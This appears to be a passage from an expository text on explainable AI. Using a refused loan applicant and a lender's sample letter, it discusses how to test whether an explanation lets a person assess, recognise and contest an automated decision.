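| Designing | How would you change the formula so that missed payments always count? |

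The applicant needs the first five to some degree, but only a developer needs the last. The lender's sample letter, which lists the inputs and says that a debt of €20,000 would be low enough, should help her most with recognising and intervening. It helps her much less with assessing, because it doesn't explain how the formula treats missed payments. A single score for "understanding" would not show this difference.

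Ability tests also have a weakness, because an applicant can answer the question about changes by repeating a sentence from the letter. Questions about new cases are harder to answer that way, which is why the teaching experiments used them. How deep the questions should go depends on the recipient. Stumpf and colleagues compare a driver, who only needs to know how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who needs to know how it works.

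The decision-support experiments mostly measured whether people reached the right answer with the AI's help. This suits loan officers and dermatologists, but not an applicant who has been refused. To learn whether an explanation helps her, researchers would have to test whether she can spot an error in her record, choose a change that would get her accepted, and recognise when she has grounds to complain.
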